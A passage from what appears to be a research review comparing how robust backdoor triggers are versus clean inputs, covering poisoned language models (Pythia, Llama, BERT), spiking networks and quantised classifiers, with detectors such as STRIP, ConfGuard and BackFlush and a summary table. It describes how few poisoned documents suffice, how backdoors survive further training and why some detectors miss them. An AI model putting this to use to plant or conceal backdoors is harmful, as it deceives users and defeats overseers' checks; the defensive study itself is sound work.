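The test would find about 238 poisoned documents in each case. Methods that set aside a fixed share of the data have the same problem. For the largest model, removing 1% of the tokens would discard 2.6 billion to catch at most 420,000 poisoned ones. Early-loss methods such as *Anti-Backdoor Learning* also track the same examples over several epochs, but language models are often trained on each pretraining document only once.

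Tests on incoming prompts, such as RAP and BEAT, don't face this problem, since their false alarms depend on the share of users' prompts that contain a trigger. These tests rely on how well the model has learned the trigger, which may depend on the number of poisoned samples. ConfGuard's repetition argument also uses this number, written as $|D| \times \lambda$. If it stays constant as the dataset grows, the formula predicts no loss of signal, though 250 repetitions may be too few to create a sequence lock.

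The result also conflicts with the kernel-regression argument for robust triggers. The argument's threshold, $\ln(1/r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean data, rises to about 13.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Extra clean data should therefore weaken the guarantee, but it hardly weakened the attack. This is probably because a rare trigger appears in no clean documents, so the model learns about it only from poisoned documents, however much clean text there is.

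Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger learned from 250 documents is as robust in a large model as in a small one. They did measure one kind of fragility in a second set of experiments, in which a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. When they replaced the trigger with a similar one, the model usually kept writing in English. The fine-tuned Llama model also usually kept refusing harmful requests when its trigger was replaced in this way. This sensitivity to small changes in the trigger fits the second view.

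The gibberish attack also shows why a model's token confidence can be either far higher or far lower in triggered responses than in clean ones, depending on what the attacker wants it to write. A model that had learned to write random tokens perfectly would give each one a tiny probability, so ConfGuard's count would never reach eleven.

### Further training and other changes to the weights

Further training also disturbs a backdoor because it changes the weights. Souly and colleagues poisoned the Pythia model in several ways until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. Backdoors that were equally successful at first weakened slowly, at different rates depending on how the poison had been mixed into the training batches. Souly and colleagues made only three such comparisons and draw no conclusion about which mixture lasts longest.

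Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, used further training to detect backdoored models. They planted nine backdoors in Llama 3.2 1B, then trained this model and a clean one on a new trigger. The backdoored model started with a lower loss, and the difference was similar whether it had one existing backdoor or nine. The detector flags a suspect model if

$$L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{suspect}} > \tau,$$

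where each $L$ is the model's initial loss on the new trigger's data and $\tau$ is a threshold. The losses converged within the first 20 training steps, so the defender has to compare them at the start.

Rachapudi and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors make new ones easier to learn, but the initial loss mostly reflects how likely the model already was to write the new target text. The targets in their experiments were hate speech, misinformation and similar statements, so a model trained to write some of them may already be more likely to write others, whatever the trigger. Testing this would require a third model, trained on the same kind of statements without triggers. The paper shows the differences as loss curves and gives no error rates for the detector.

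The result compares two models rather than individual inputs, and it uses a trigger that the defender chose. It therefore doesn't show whether a prompt with the attacker's trigger would withstand a disturbance better than a clean one.

The defence in the same paper is more relevant to the gap. It trains the backdoored model on additional clean data, then makes it unlearn that data by turning its internal representations in the opposite direction. Across three models (the paper gives conflicting sizes for two of them), the attack success rate fell from 93–99% to below 1%, while accuracy on clean questions changed by less than two percentage points. Triggered behaviour therefore seems much more fragile than clean behaviour under this change to the weights. However, the comparison is uneven because the training loss includes a term that preserves the clean answers and none that preserves the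 backdoor. Continued training on clean data has the same bias.

### Spiking networks and quantised models

Some researchers have looked for the gap in spiking neural networks, which process information as brief pulses over time. Each neuron builds up a charge, called its membrane potential, and emits a pulse when the charge reaches a threshold. These networks often work with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images.

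Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, found that the target class in a backdoored network had an unusually high average membrane potential even on clean inputs. Their detector, TMPBD, searches for an artificial input that maximises the lead of each class over the others,

$$r_c = \max_x \Big(\bar V_c(x) - \max_{k \ne c}\bar V_k(x)\Big),$$

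where $\bar V_c(x)$ is the average potential of the output neurons for class $c$. It flags the network if the largest $r_c$ is a statistical outlier. Across three datasets and three kinds of trigger, it detected 90–100% of backdoored networks and correctly passed 80–90% of clean ones. A backdoor evidently increases the margin that the target class can reach. But this is a property of the class, and doesn't show how much disturbance a particular triggered input can withstand.

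Li and colleagues also limited the strength of some signals between neurons. This cut the strongest attack's success rate from 100% to an average of 8.4% without reducing clean accuracy. They chose the limits to preserve the network's behaviour on clean data, so this comparison favours clean inputs, as in *BackFlush*.

Tests on individual inputs have found little difference between triggered and clean inputs in spiking networks. *Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning* (2024) applied STRIP to networks that many devices had trained jointly, and the entropies of triggered and clean inputs overlapped in every scenario. In *T-Backdoor* (2026), which studies triggers hidden in the timing of events, STRIP and TMPBD both failed in several scenarios.

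STRIP is hard to adapt to this kind of data because its overlay can destroy a timing trigger. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes one version that combines the total activity of two recordings and spreads it evenly over time. This removes all timing information, so an attack that depends on timing could look fragile or absent even if it would have survived a gentler overlay.

A gap can also appear after quantisation, which compresses a network by storing its weights with fewer bits and slightly changes their values. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor in image classifiers that stays inactive until quantisation. Triggered and clean images both had high STRIP entropies before quantisation, but the triggered images had low entropies afterwards. A defender who tested only the original network would therefore have found no gap.

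### The evidence by architecture and task

The table combines these results with the main ones from classifiers. The direction column gives the robustness of triggered inputs relative to clean ones. An empty disturbance cell means the main test disturbed neither the inputs nor the weights, and an empty direction cell means the researchers did not compare the robustness of the two groups. MeCa also worked on MobileNetV2, but the table omits that result because the test measured the success of a defence.

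| Architecture | Task | Disturbance | Direction of the gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Image classification | Overlaying other images | More robust for most triggers tested | Gao and colleagues |
| ResNet | Image classification | PGD | More robust for six attacks | Yin and colleagues |
| ResNet | Image classification | Small adversarial pixel changes | More robust for some attacks, similar or more fragile for others | Zhao and Wressnegger |
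| ResNet | Image classification | Flipping or shrinking | More fragile for most triggers tested | Li and colleagues (2020) |
| Vision transformer | Image classification | PGD | | Karayalçin and colleagues |
| Quantised image classifier | Image classification | Overlaying other images | More robust once the backdoor is active | *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* |
| BERT | Text classification | Adding a word | More robust | Yang and colleagues |
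| BERT | Text classification | Flipping neuron outputs | More robust | Wei and colleagues |
| Llama, Mistral, GPT-3.5-turbo | Refusing harmful requests | Deleting words or paraphrasing | More fragile, except for one trigger under deletion | Yi and colleagues |
| Llama, Mistral, GPT-3.5-turbo | Refusing harmful requests | Adding a harmful request | | Yi and colleagues |
| Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek | Answering questions and chat | | | Wang and colleagues |
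| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Answering questions | | | Zanbaghi and colleagues |
| Pythia | Continuing text | Further clean training | More fragile, but training favours clean behaviour | Souly and colleagues |
| Llama, Mistral, Qwen | Answering questions | Learning and unlearning extra data | More fragile, but training protects clean answers | Rachapudi and colleagues |
| Spiking network | Classifying event-camera data | Overlaying other recordings | No clear gap | *Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning* |
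| Spiking network | Classifying event-camera data | Limiting signals between neurons | More fragile, but the limits protect clean behaviour | Li and colleagues |
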